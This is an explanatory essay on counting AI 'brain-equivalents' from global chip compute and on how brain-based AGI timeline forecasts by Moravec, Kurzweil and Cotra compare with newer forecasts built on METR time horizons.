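Dividing the total FLOP/s of the world's chips by a brain figure gives a number of "brain-equivalents". *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* does this for 2024. It starts with the 47 gigawatts that data centres used, removes the share that went to cooling and other overheads, and assumes that 5 to 30 percent of the rest powered AI. At 1e12 FLOP per joule, that power supports between 1.8e21 and 1.1e22 FLOP/s.

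The table keeps those chips fixed and changes only the brain figure:

| FLOP/s for one brain | Brain-equivalents, low estimate of chips | Brain-equivalents, high estimate of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 180 million | 1.1 billion |
| 1e14 | 18 million | 110 million |
| 1e15 | 1.8 million | 11 million |
| 1e16 | 180,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1e17 | 18,000 | 110,000 |

The same chips could therefore be equivalent to the population of a small town or to more than an eighth of humanity. Uncertainty about the chips contributes a factor of 6, and uncertainty about the brain a factor of 10,000. With steady growth in computing, a 10,000-fold error shifts a forecast date by some years, but it makes a count wrong by the full factor of 10,000.

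*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 1e16 FLOP/s per brain, allows for a tenfold error either way, and treats the result only as a yardstick. Its main conclusion, that energy isn't what currently limits machine cognition, is supported by the total FLOP/s without any conversion into brains. Its more vivid claims are less secure because they depend on the brain figure. For example, it estimates that a civilisation using as much power as its planet receives in sunlight could run about one digital mind per person on 1 percent of that power. At 1e17 FLOP/s per brain, the same 1 percent would run one mind for every eight people, and at 1e13 it would run more than 1,000 per person.

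Memory could reduce these numbers much further. If the high estimate of 1.1e22 FLOP/s came from Nvidia's Rubin chips at their 16-bit peak, there would be 2.75 million chips. At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, they could do the arithmetic for 11 million brains. But if each brain had its own 1e14 synaptic weights, the chips' memory could hold only about 7,900 brains.

Shiller combines a count based on chips with one based on demand, for example how many people will want virtual friends or AI secretaries. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He defines a digital mind by traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. A system can qualify without having all of these traits, and even without being intelligent.

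The compute needed to match a human brain is the wrong quantity for this purpose, because a virtual friend doesn't have to do everything a person can. If it ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, it would use far less than 1e15 FLOP/s while writing and almost nothing while its user was asleep. Shiller's conclusion that compute probably won't be the main limit on these systems therefore still holds, and a lower figure per mind would strengthen it. His estimates based on demand also don't depend on the brain figure.

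Other forecasts estimate the number of AI copies from training compute. In a comment on *Counting AGIs*, Byrnes cites Karnofsky's 2022 claim that whoever creates the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. At 1e15 FLOP/s per copy, running 300 million copies for a year takes about 1e31 FLOP, roughly 20,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Grok 4's training compute would be enough to run only about 16,000 such copies for a year. If an AI learned as efficiently as a person, who can become an engineer in 20 years, its training compute would be enough to run only 20 copies for a year. The number of copies therefore depends on how efficiently the AI learns, as well as on how much computation the brain does.

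### How the forecasts have fared

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the early brain-based forecasts have held up surprisingly well compared with what most people expected at the time. Moravec's date of 2010 was wrong, and in 1999 he moved it to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. That still looks possible, although AI agents fail at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

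However, a good forecast date isn't strong evidence for the brain figure behind it. Kurzweil's figure was 20 times Carlsmith's, which made his date later, but he also left out training, which made it earlier.

Cotra's median now looks too late. She moved it to 2040 in 2022, and Alexander reported in early 2026 that most serious estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He attributes the error to her forecast of algorithmic progress, not her brain figure. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network had fallen 44-fold by 2019. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, at about 30 percent per year, but later data from Epoch AI put the rate at about 200 percent.

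As a result, effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew about 10.7-fold per year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander puts the gap that AI had to cross at about twelve powers of ten, which takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When the analyst John Crox put the newer growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

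The brain figure still matters, though. The table shows how much later AI would arrive if the true figure were 100 times higher:

| Effect on training compute | Delay at 3.6-fold growth per year | Delay at 10.7-fold growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 100-fold | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Rises 10,000-fold | 7.2 years | 3.9 years |

The second row applies if a network 100 times larger also needs 100 times as much training data. An error of that size in the brain figure would be smaller than Cotra's error in the growth rate, but not negligible.

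Some leading forecasters have replaced brain figures with measurements of what AI can do. The AI Futures Project uses tests by the evaluation group METR, which rates each software task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it can usually complete. The project's forecasters extend the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to take over all of an AI company's coding. They consider this better evidence than comparisons with the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds evidence from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their work.

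Cotra has made a similar change. She now works at METR, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) she uses time horizons to judge her predictions. Within a couple of months, her January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 seemed much too conservative to her.

Forecasts based on time horizons don't require an estimate of how many FLOP it takes to match a synapse, but forecasters still have to guess how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace a programmer. Coding tests may also be a poor guide to other work. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures model, gave a 10 percent chance that AI would take over all of a company's coding by mid-2027, 50 percent by mid-2032 and 90 percent by 2085.
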